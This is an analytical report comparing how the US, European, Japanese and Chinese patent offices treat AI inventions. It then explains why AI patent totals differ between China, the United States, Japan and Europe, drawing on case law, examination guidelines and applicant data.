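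The company should therefore include accuracy measurements in its European application. These would answer the objection raised in Google's case, but the claim would probably still need a technical use, such as recognising objects in images, or a link to particular hardware. The 2026 edition of the guidelines, scheduled to take effect on 1 April 2026, also repeats that applicants must disclose their mathematical methods and training data in enough detail, according to Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO Guidelines*.

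Japan's Patent Act defines an invention as a creation of technical ideas that uses the laws of nature. For software, the JPO requires a claim to show how the program and the hardware work together to process information for a specific purpose. The JPO published AI case examples in 2019 and added more in 2024. Its wider set of software examples includes a trained model that turns hotel reviews into scores. The JPO treats this model as eligible even though its purpose is commercial. The company's claim would probably qualify if it described how the computer stores and adjusts the network's connections, so obviousness is again the likelier obstacle.

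The EPO refused Mitsubishi's application, but other offices allowed it, and the JPO's search for the international application found only background documents, according to Reddie & Grose's *T 0702/20* (2023). The JPO's search concerned earlier inventions and was not a ruling on whether a neural network of this kind is eligible for a patent.

Chinese patent law excludes "rules and methods for mental activities", which include pure algorithms, and requires a technical solution, one that uses the laws of nature to solve a technical problem. Since January 2024, the CNIPA's examination guidelines have accepted an improved algorithm if it has a specific technical link to the computer's internal structure and makes the hardware perform better. The CNIPA's explanation of the change, *《专利审查指南》（2023）修改解读（四）* (2024), lists reduced data storage among the improvements that count. The current guidelines,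 in force since 1 January 2026 under the CNIPA's Order No. 84, keep this test.

The CNIPA's guide for AI applicants, *人工智能相关发明专利申请指引（试行）* (2024), gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable claims. One acceptable method compresses a neural network to fit a memristor accelerator, a chip that calculates within its memory. Another uses one processor or several, depending on the amount of training data, and qualifies even though the hardware stays the same. A claim to training with a better loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors, fails if it mentions only an ordinary processor and memory. An applicant should therefore claim how its method fits the network to the computer's memory, because describing only the mathematics and a standard computer risks a refusal.

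### A model that predicts customer demand

Now suppose the company invents a model that predicts how many units of a product customers will buy. The table shows whether each of the two inventions would likely be eligible for a patent or, at the EPO, whether the AI would likely count towards an inventive step.

| Office | Memory-saving training | Demand forecast |
|---|---|---|
| USPTO | Good prospects if the claim contains the steps that save memory | Poor prospects if it applies ordinary machine learning to sales data |
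| EPO | Poor prospects without a technical use or a link to hardware | Poor prospects, because predicting sales is a business aim |
| JPO | Good prospects | Good prospects if the claim describes the data processing |
| CNIPA | Good prospects if the method is adapted to the computer | Uncertain, depending on the data and the relation between them |

In the United States, the main obstacle is *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, which the Federal Circuit, the appeal court for patents, decided in April 2025. Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and television programmes. The court held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not eligible for a patent. A demand forecast that uses a standard model would probably be ineligible too, unless the company had improved the model itself.

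The USPTO's recent guidance is more favourable to AI applicants than this judgment. Vakil and Wray (2026), in *Patent Eligibility Faces Widening Gap Between USPTO, Courts*, warn that the courts may not share the USPTO's approach. In August 2026, Banner Witcoff's *Patent Eligibility Bulletin* (2026) reported another Federal Circuit decision that reinforced the limits on patenting machine learning. An examiner may therefore grant a patent that a court later cancels, and it would still appear in a count of grants.

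At the EPO, a claim to the forecast passes Article 52 if it includes a computer, but the forecast's business purpose does not count toward inventive step. The company would have a better chance of getting a patent if it predicted demand on a computer network and used the prediction to divide work between servers, because the EPO lists load distribution as a technical purpose.

One of the JPO's AI examples closely resembles the company's invention. It describes a system that predicts a product's sales from online advertising and mentions on the web, then plans production. The JPO considers the description adequate because a specialist could assume that these data are related to sales. The example is about the adequacy of the description, not eligibility, but together with the hotel example it suggests that a commercial purpose is not a major obstacle in Japan.

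China's position is the hardest to predict. The CNIPA accepts a method that estimates how likely customers are to use electronic coupons, reasoning that large groups behave in regular patterns that reflect natural laws. It rejects methods for predicting financial prices because those prices follow economic laws. The office could accept or reject a demand forecast. The forecast would resemble the coupon method if it used shoppers' browsing and buying habits, and the financial price methods if it relied on prices and incomes.

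The 2026 guidelines add two obstacles. In one example, a shop secretly uses facial recognition to learn which mattresses customers prefer, and the application fails because collecting the data breaks privacy law. In another, an applicant counts ships in photographs with a method already used to count fruit on trees. This application fails for lack of an inventive step, because the applicant changed only the data. The American court in *Recentive* raised much the same objection, but treated it as a question of eligibility.

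### Effects of Alice and later guidance on patent numbers

*Adjusting to Alice* (2020), by USPTO economists Toole and Pairolero, measured the judgment's effect on examination in 33 affected technology areas. In the 18 months after *Alice*, the chance that an examiner's first decision included an eligibility rejection rose by 31%. In January 2019, the USPTO issued guidance that introduced the test of practical use, and the chance of such a rejection fell by 25% over the following year.

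The study also found that variation among examiners in these decisions rose by 26% after *Alice* and fell by 44% after the 2019 guidance. Examiners still differ, and Keane and Sigmon (2026) write in *Patent Eligibility Bulletin* that results at the USPTO have often depended largely on the examiner.

These percentages describe first rejections, after which applicants can still get a patent by arguing or rewriting their claims. If 20 in every 100 applications had faced an eligibility rejection before *Alice*, a 31% increase would mean about 26 afterwards. Even if all six additional applicants gave up, the number of applications that could lead to patents would fall by only 6%. The loss could be larger if *Alice* also discouraged companies from filing, which a study of rejections cannot measure.

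American AI patenting kept growing for years after *Alice*, according to Stanford's AI Index, and AI's share of all USPTO grants also rose in Fang and colleagues' data. Growth might have been faster without the judgment. The AI Index's latest grants date from 2024, which is too early to show the effect of *Desjardins*.

China's change of January 2024 is another rough test. China's share of the world's AI grants rose by 4.8 percentage points in 2023, before the change, and by 4.5 points in 2024. There was no jump in the first year, but the change may have had little effect on many of that year's decisions. Not every change has made patents easier to obtain. Marks & Clerk's *AI inventiveness under China’s amended Patent Examination Guidelines* describes the 2026 approach to inventive step as often stricter than the previous one.

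### Comparing grant rates fairly

An office's grant rate is a poor measure of how strict its rules are, because each office receives different applications. A lenient office with many weak applications can have the same rate as a strict office with strong ones. It is fairer to compare how several offices treat the same inventions, as with Mitsubishi's neural network. One such case shows that the rules can affect the outcome, but not how often they do.

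Webster, Jensen and Palangkaraya found in *Patent Examination Outcomes and the National Treatment Principle* (2014) that domestic inventors were more likely than foreign ones to receive a patent at the EPO and JPO. In *Technology Protectionism and the Patent System* (2022), de Rassenfosse and Raiteri found bias against foreigners at the Chinese office in technologies the government considers strategic. Both studies use applications from before the current AI boom, so neither gives a grant rate for today's AI patents.

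They show that applicants may be treated differently under the same rules. The effect on China's total is probably small, because few of the CNIPA's applications come from abroad. Bias could matter more to a foreign company that needs protection in China.

### Secrecy, publication and copyright

A company that can get a patent may still not want one. If a developer releases an AI model, competitors can examine it, but they usually can't see how it was trained. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, they see only its answers. For the same reason, the company might never discover that a rival was using the memory-saving training method, so a patent on it would be hard to enforce.

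The patent application would also disclose the method to rivals. Since January 2026, the CNIPA's guidelines have generally required applicants who build or train a model to describe its necessary modules, layers or connections, and the steps and parameters needed for training. The EPO requires applicants to disclose any characteristics of the training data needed to reproduce the technical effect, but not normally the data themselves.

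A trade secret avoids this disclosure and can last for more than 20 years. It protects against theft, but not against a rival who makes the same discovery independently and may even be able to patent it. When OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023, it kept the model's size, hardware, training data and training method secret, partly for competitive reasons.

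Publishing an idea lets everyone use it, unless a patent covers it, and prevents others from patenting it later. Companies publish to attract researchers and to encourage others to build on their tools. They can also apply for a patent before publishing. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in a 2017 paper, and Google received a US patent on it in 2019.

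US law gives inventors a year to file for a patent after they publish. The EPO and CNIPA allow this only in narrow cases, so a company that publishes first usually loses the chance of a patent there. A research group that publishes before filing may therefore have patents in the United States but none in Europe or China for the same work.

Copyright protects the code for a training method without the developer having to apply for it. It doesn't protect the method itself, so a rival can write new code that does the same thing. A company can combine copyright with secrecy by keeping its code private, or release the code under a licence that sets conditions for its use, but neither choice adds to a patent count.

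### The patents of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of large language models, are not among the largest American patent owners. Each must have fewer patent families than IBM, which ranks third among American companies in WIPO's list for generative AI, with 821. They probably have far fewer, because both companies are young and OpenAI's patents on language models are recent.

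In January 2024, more than a year after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI received a US patent on inserting text with a language model. The patent belongs to OpenAI OpCo, so a search must include that company's name as well as its parent's. Any current search also misses a fast-growing company's newest applications because of the publication delay. OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only defensively, which suggests that it does not rely on them to keep rivals out.

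The same list shows why the number of patents is a poor measure of AI capability. State Grid, the Chinese electricity network operator, has more generative AI patent families than Alphabet, but this does not mean it builds better AI models.

Secrecy at a few American companies could make the United States look weaker than it is, but it would not change the ranking. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each had as many generative AI patent families as Tencent, which has 2,702. The American inventor total for 2014–2023 would then rise from 6,276 to 11,680, and China's total of 38,210 would still be more than three times as high. Secrecy could explain the gap only if it were widespread among American companies and much rarer among Chinese ones.

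### How much of the gap could be legal?

Each patent office applies its eligibility rules equally to applicants from every country. At the USPTO, *Alice* applies to American and Japanese inventors alike, so it cannot directly explain why the Americans receive far more AI patents there.

Worldwide totals are different because most inventors file first at home and so face different rules. But the legal effect would have to be enormous to explain China's lead. In the AI Index, the CNIPA granted about six times as many AI patents as the USPTO in 2024. If American law had blocked half of the AI patents that the USPTO would otherwise have granted, removing that obstacle would double the American total, which would still be less than a third of China's. The law would have to block about five in every six to explain the whole gap.

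In Fang and colleagues' data, AI made up almost the same share of American and Chinese patents in 2023, although a law this strict should also make the American share smaller. This makes it unlikely that eligibility rules are the main reason for China's larger total. The law could still have an effect, because American companies might do more AI research and lose more of their applications.

The EPO's rules may have a greater effect on Europe's total, but doubling Europe's AI grants would still leave it with less than half the American number. If the EPO's strict rules lead it to refuse a European invention that the USPTO patents, the AI Index credits the invention to the United States, while inventor and applicant counts still credit it to Europe. Favourable rules do not guarantee a high total either. Japan's rules are probably the most favourable of the four for a demand forecast, yet the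 JPO granted only about a third as many AI patents as the USPTO in 2024.

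## Europe and Japan: different firms behind modest totals

Guidetti and colleagues place both Europe and Japan between China's state-led system and the market-led American one, but the two have very different patent holders. *Owning the Intelligence* counts 36,436 AI patents granted in 2010–2023 to 2,092 applicants in Japan, and 16,689 to 2,693 applicants in the European Union (EU). That is an average of about 17 patents per applicant in Japan and about six in the EU. Common explanations for Europe's low total, such as scarce venture capital, fragmented markets and university patenting rules, account for little of the gap with Japan.

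### Patents per applicant

The published EU figures leave out Denmark, and the study's EU total for patents in all fields is also short by exactly Denmark's number. The table adds Denmark back and lists the United Kingdom and Switzerland separately because neither belongs to the EU.

| Applicants in | AI patents | Applicants | Patents per applicant | Average age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 36,436 | 2,092 | 17.4 | 48 |
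| European Union | 17,021 | 2,781 | 6.1 | 31 |
| Germany (also in the EU total) | 6,971 | 825 | 8.4 | 40 |
| United Kingdom | 2,517 | 782 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Switzerland | 1,163 | 241 | 4.8 | 33 |
| South Korea | 38,054 | 6,237 | 6.1 | 16 |

Adding the United Kingdom and Switzerland raises the European total to 20,701, or 57% of Japan's. It also lowers the average to 5.4 patents per applicant, because both countries have many small applicants. Norway, which is also outside the EU, would add only 112 patents.

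Japan has three quarters as many applicants as the EU but 2.85 times as many patents per applicant, so its total is 2.14 times as large. If EU applicants matched the Japanese average, they would have about 48,000 patents, more than Japan has now. South Korea's applicants average the same number of patents as the EU's, but South Korea also reaches a high total because it has more than twice as many applicants.

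Excluding the three largest applicants on each side lowers the average to 14.5 in Japan and 5.3 in the EU, so a few giant companies do not account for the difference. Japan must therefore have many more applicants with large or medium-sized patent collections. The averages are imprecise because the data can list several subsidiaries of one group as separate applicants. If European groups spread their filings over more subsidiaries than Japanese groups do, the difference per applicant will look too large, although the totals will still be right.

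Japan also leads Europe in total patents. In this dataset, Japanese applicants have 2.11 million patents in all fields, and EU applicants, including Danish ones, have 0.99 million. AI makes up 1.7% of both totals. The study's totals for all fields are doubtful for China and the United States, and they may contain errors here too. If they are roughly right, Europe has fewer AI patents than Japan mainly because it has fewer patents overall.

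### Japan's electronics and machinery companies

The three largest Japanese applicants are NEC (2,444 AI patents), Fujitsu (2,013) and Mitsubishi Electric (1,679). They were founded in 1899, 1935 and 1921 respectively, and together they hold 17% of Japan's total. The average Japanese applicant is 48 years old, compared with 17 for China and 31 for the United States.

These ages are only a rough guide. The average gives a company with one patent the same weight as NEC, and the founding date is missing for 11% of applicants worldwide. Reorganisations can also make an old institution look young. For example, the data list 2001 as the founding year of Zhejiang University, which opened in 1897.

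The Japan Patent Attorneys Association's *AI Related Inventions in Japan* (2024) lists the 20 largest applicants for AI patents at the JPO. Fujitsu leads with 1,426 applications, followed by the telecommunications company NTT (1,123), Hitachi (921), Canon (911), NEC (806) and Toyota (743). The list also includes FANUC, which makes industrial robots. Sixteen of the 20 are Japanese companies, and the others are Google, IBM, Baidu and Philips. The list has no universities, unlike the list of the largest holders at the Chinese office.

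This list fits a system in which large companies do their own research and patent the results. Many have had central laboratories for decades. Hitachi opened its own in 1942. The companies probably fund most of this work themselves, because Japan has little venture capital. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, reproduces OECD figures that put venture capital investment in Japanese AI at only $12 billion for 2012–2024.

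Many of these companies' AI patents do not involve deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. In the association's list, 44% of Fujitsu's applications mention it, as do 41% of Hitachi's and 39% of NEC's, compared with 78% of Baidu's. Canon, another Japanese electronics company, is closer to Baidu, at 69%.

### The Fifth Generation project

The Japanese government was also an early sponsor of AI research. In 1982 its trade and industry ministry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge by running many steps of logic in parallel. The project spent more than 50 billion yen over ten years. Eight manufacturers, including Fujitsu, NEC, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric, lent researchers, who worked together at a new institute in Tokyo.

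The project produced working machines but little commercial success, partly because ordinary computers improved quickly. A successor, the Real World Computing programme, ran from 1992 to 2001 and included work on neural networks.

The Fifth Generation project may have contributed to Japan's sizeable share of early AI patents, but its direct effect on recent totals must be small. Any patents from the 1980s have expired, and machine learning has largely replaced the logic-based methods the project developed. The project could still have had a lasting effect by training researchers who later led company laboratories.

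The leading role of the same companies today is weak evidence for this, because they were already among Japan's largest electronics manufacturers when the ministry chose them. Canon was not one of the eight, yet it now ranks fourth at the JPO. A better test would compare the later AI patents of participants with those of similar companies that did not take part.

Current government plans cannot explain the totals either. The EU's AI Continent Action Plan dates from April 2025 and Japan's Basic AI Plan from December 2025, both after the last patents in the applicant data.

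### The JPO's survey of AI inventions

The Japan Patent Office's *Recent Trends in AI-related Inventions* (2026) covers applications filed in Japan up to 2023. It uses two definitions:

- **Core AI inventions** carry the classification code G06N, for computing based on specific models such as neural networks. The JPO leaves out the part of this code that covers quantum computing.
- **AI-related inventions** include the core inventions and also those that apply AI in other fields, such as image processing or business software.

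Applicants filed about 11,400 AI-related patent applications in Japan in 2023, after rapid growth since 2014. Only about 2,400 of these were for core AI, and that number has been flat in recent years. Japan's growth has therefore come from uses of AI, which fits the kind of company that patents there. Patent applications that mention transformers are still increasing, while those that mention older types of neural network have declined since 2021.

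The Japan Patent Office (JPO) found that AI-related applications have recently increased most in business software, and it attributes this increase to generative AI. SoftBank may account for much of it. If SoftBank filed all its 2023 generative AI applications in Japan and the JPO counted them as AI-related, they made up about a quarter of that year's AI-related total.

The definition of AI affects comparisons between offices. For core AI in 2023, the JPO counts 101,459 applications in China and 19,336 in the United States, which are 42 times and eight times Japan's total of about 2,400. Comparing the American core figure with Japan's broader count of 11,400 would wrongly suggest that the two countries were fairly close.

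Japanese applicants filed the most core AI applications in Japan in 2014–2023, followed by American and Chinese ones. In China, Chinese applicants filed 91.3%.

### Europe's manufacturers

Manufacturers hold almost half of the EU's AI patents, compared with 23% worldwide, according to *Owning the Intelligence*. Most of these manufacturers make electronics, electrical equipment or vehicles. The EU's mix of applicants by industry is close to the world average, so manufacturers are about as common among applicants there as elsewhere. If they make up a quarter of EU applicants, as they do worldwide, they average about 12 patents each, compared with about four for other EU applicants.

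The study does not report Japan's share for manufacturing, and industry codes could make that figure misleading anyway. The data classify NEC and Fujitsu as information and communication companies, although both have also long made hardware.

Universities and other educational bodies hold less than 3% of the EU's AI patents, compared with 18% worldwide. If their share in the EU rose to 18% and other holders' patents stayed the same, the EU would gain about 3,200 to 3,700 patents. Its total would then be just over 20,000, still far behind Japan's.

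The largest European applicant is Philips, which ranks 60th in the world with 956 patents. Bosch is 66th with 858, and the consulting company Accenture, legally based in Ireland, is 98th with 616. Philips is a large patent holder in other fields. It filed 1,289 applications at the European Patent Office in 2025 alone, according to the office's *EPO Technology Dashboard 2025* (2026). That is more than all the AI patents it received in 14 years.

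Germany has 42% of the published EU total, followed by France (13%), the Netherlands (12%), Sweden (9%) and Ireland (7%). Some of these totals depend heavily on one company. Philips holds about half of the Dutch patents and Accenture just over half of the Irish ones, while Bosch holds only an eighth of Germany's.

### AI applications at the EPO

Europe does better in the EPO's figures. European applicants filed 34% of the office's AI applications in 2025, narrowly ahead of US applicants, according to Agence Europe's *United States remains leading country of origin for European patent applications*. "Europe" here means the EPO's 39 member states, which include the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The office assigns each application to the country of the first-named applicant.

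The European Patent Office's *Insight into computer technologies* gives the change in AI applications from 2024 to 2025.

| Applicants in | Change |
|---|---|
| United States | +26.4% |
| South Korea | +16.5% |
| China | +3.9% |
| Europe | +2.6% |
| Japan | −8.6% |
| All countries | +9.5% |

Applications from the United Kingdom rose by 28.8% and those from France by 19.0%, but those from Germany, which still has by far the most in Europe, fell by 1.1%. Europe's overall share must have been about 36% in 2024. Another year of similar growth would put the United States clearly ahead.

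Europe's lead also depends on the field. Europe is well ahead of the United States in image and video recognition, which is useful for cars and medical equipment. The United States leads in neural networks, which account for most AI patent applications at the EPO, and in other machine learning. The top European applicants include Bosch, Siemens, Ericsson, Nokia, Philips and Thales, most of which make industrial, medical or communications equipment.

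The EPO is the home office for European companies, so a narrow lead there does not mean that Europe leads the world. European applicants also have a smaller share of the EPO's AI applications than of its applications overall (42.9% in 2025), so AI is a relative weakness for Europe even with a home advantage.

### Is venture capital the problem?

Venture capital is a poor predictor of AI patent totals. According to MUFG, the EU received $73 billion in AI venture capital from 2012 to 2024, compared with $598 billion for the United States and $276 billion for China. The EU received six times as much as Japan but has fewer than half as many AI patents. China received 3.8 times as much as the EU and has 13 times as many patents.

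The funding gap with China has since closed. According to the OECD, AI companies in the EU received $15.8 billion in 2025 and those in China $13.9 billion, while American companies received about 75% of the world total. The funding shortage may still make it harder for Europe to build leading AI models, but a European company like OpenAI would probably add little to a patent count.

### Fragmented markets

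Companies in the EU face several languages and national systems, which can make it harder to grow. This could explain why European applicants have few patents each. The European Patent Office's *The role of European universities in patenting and innovation* (2024) gives some evidence that Europe's research markets are divided. Of the outside applicants that patented university researchers' inventions, 76% were in the university's own country and only 15% were elsewhere in Europe.

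After the European Patent Office grants a patent, the owner traditionally has to bring it into force country by country. Since 2023, owners have been able to request a Unitary Patent instead, which covers 18 EU states. They did so for 28.7% of the patents granted in 2025, according to the Office's *Demand for European patents exceeds 200 000 for first time* (2026). The reform came too late to affect most of the 2010–2023 total. The old system also cannot have lowered a count of inventions much, unless its costs discouraged inventors from patenting at all.

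Market size does not seem to be Europe's main problem. Germany, with 84 million people, has 83 AI patents per million people, while Japan, with 123 million, has 296 per million. South Korea has 52 million people and more than twice as many AI patents as the whole EU. South Korean companies sell heavily abroad, so a small home market need not limit patenting. Fragmentation may still hold back European companies, but a large, unified home market would not be enough to produce a total like Japan's.

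### University patenting rules

The university share in Europe is small partly because others file many of the patent applications on university researchers' inventions. In 2000–2019, companies filed most of these European patent applications that universities did not file, and universities filed only about a third of the total. That share has since grown. According to the European Patent Office's *The role of European public research in patenting and innovation* (2025), universities filed 4.4% of all European applicants' applications in 2016–2020, and their researchers were inventors on another 4.3% that others filed.

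Public research organisations, such as Germany's Fraunhofer Society, filed a further 4.6%. Their patents may not appear under education in the AI data, because research institutes have a separate industry code. These figures cover all technologies, but they suggest that European public research contributes more to AI patents than the figure of less than 3% implies. They do not explain Europe's low total, because that total already includes university inventions patented by European companies.

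Rules on who owns university inventions could lower the total by discouraging researchers from patenting. Under "professor's privilege", university researchers own their inventions. Germany, Denmark, Austria, Norway and Finland ended it between 2001 and 2007, usually to encourage universities to commercialise research. *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege* (Hvide and Jones, 2018) found that patenting by Norwegian university researchers fell by 50% after the reform. The researchers also founded fewer start-ups, and the quality of both patents and start-ups declined.

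Even an effect this large would explain little of the gap. University inventions, including those that companies filed, made up 10.2% of European applications in 2019. If every EU country had lost half of its university patents, and AI resembled other fields, restoring them would raise the EU's total from about 17,000 to 18,700.

The lack of a general grace period at the European Patent Office (EPO) is another obstacle for inventors who publish before filing. Japan, South Korea and the United States all have one. An EPO survey estimated the resulting loss at 7.8% of university applications and 3.7% of those from public research organisations, according to Science|Business. Companies usually avoid the problem by delaying publication, which they had to do for 2.3% of applications, according to the EPO's *The European patent system and the grace period*.

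If universities hold 3% of the EU's AI patents and lose 7.8% of their potential applications in this way, they lost only about 40 patents to the rule in 14 years. AI researchers often publish quickly, so their losses may be higher than average, but even ten times as many lost patents would be a small part of the gap.

### Foreign-owned laboratories

European researchers may also produce inventions that count for other countries because foreign companies own their laboratories. Some national totals fit this explanation. Counting patents by parent company instead of by applicant lowers the British total by 11%, the Swedish total by 14% and the French total by 7%. The EU total, however, rises by 818 patents, because EU groups own slightly more patents through foreign subsidiaries than foreign groups own through subsidiaries in the EU.

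This test misses inventions that a foreign parent files in its own name, but inventor counts include them. In WIPO's data on generative AI for 2014–2023, Germany and the United Kingdom together have less than half as many patent families as Japan. So foreign ownership probably hides some European research, but apparently not enough to close the gap with Japan.

### Does EU membership increase citations?

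EU patents cite American AI patents 55,021 times and the EU's own 19,498 times. Santarlasci and colleagues take this as a sign that Europe adopts technology developed elsewhere. But there are nearly five times as many American patents to cite. Per available patent, EU patents cite American AI 0.7 times and European AI 1.1 times, so they cite European work at a higher rate. This difference could come entirely from citations within single countries, such as German patents citing other German patents.

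To find out whether EU membership increases citations between countries, the study uses a gravity model. Economists developed these models for trade, which tends to be greater between large economies that are close together. In this version, the expected number of citations from one country to another depends on how many AI patents each has, how similar their technologies are, the distance between them and other factors. In simplified form:

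expected citations = exp(a + b × log of citing country's patents + c × log of cited country's patents + d × EU pair + other terms)

"EU pair" is 1 if both countries are EU members and 0 otherwise, so joint membership multiplies the expected number of citations by exp(d). The estimate of d is −0.363, which would mean 30% fewer citations, but its standard error is 0.357. The 95% confidence interval runs from 65% fewer citations to 40% more, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial increase. A second version, limited to pairs of countries with at least one citation, gives almost the same estimate.

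The model also has separate terms for membership and for things that membership may influence. If the single market makes members' technologies more alike, and this leads to more citations, the increase counts as an effect of similarity. Trade agreements have their own term too, and EU members presumably share such an agreement, so "EU pair" measures only what membership adds to it.

Few countries joined or left the EU in 2010–2023, so the estimate comes mainly from comparing different pairs of countries rather than from what happened when a country joined. Santarlasci and colleagues conclude that European integration has not yet produced a cohesive AI innovation system. Their model is consistent with this conclusion but does not establish it. The model also cannot explain why Europe has few AI patents, because it takes each country's number of patents as given.

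### Patents filed abroad

Europe and Japan look stronger when a count gives weight to patents' protection or influence abroad. The EU leads in foreign citations per patent, but it has so few patents that Japan still receives more foreign citations in total.

Japanese applicants also file abroad far more often than Chinese ones, which could change the ranking. The applicant data do not show which AI patents have foreign counterparts, but rates from other fields allow a rough estimate. If half of American and Japanese AI patents have foreign counterparts, as with robots, and 5% to 7.3% of Chinese ones do, the United States would have about 40,000 international families, Japan 18,000 and China between 11,000 and 16,000. Japan would overtake China, but its position relative to South Korea would remain uncertain.

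In this estimate, the EU would need foreign filings for 65% to 95% of its AI patents to match China, and it could not match Japan even if all of them had foreign filings. The EU's rate also depends on what counts as foreign. A German company that files first at the German patent office and then at the EPO has documents from two offices. That meets WIPO's definition of an international family, even if the company never seeks protection outside Germany.
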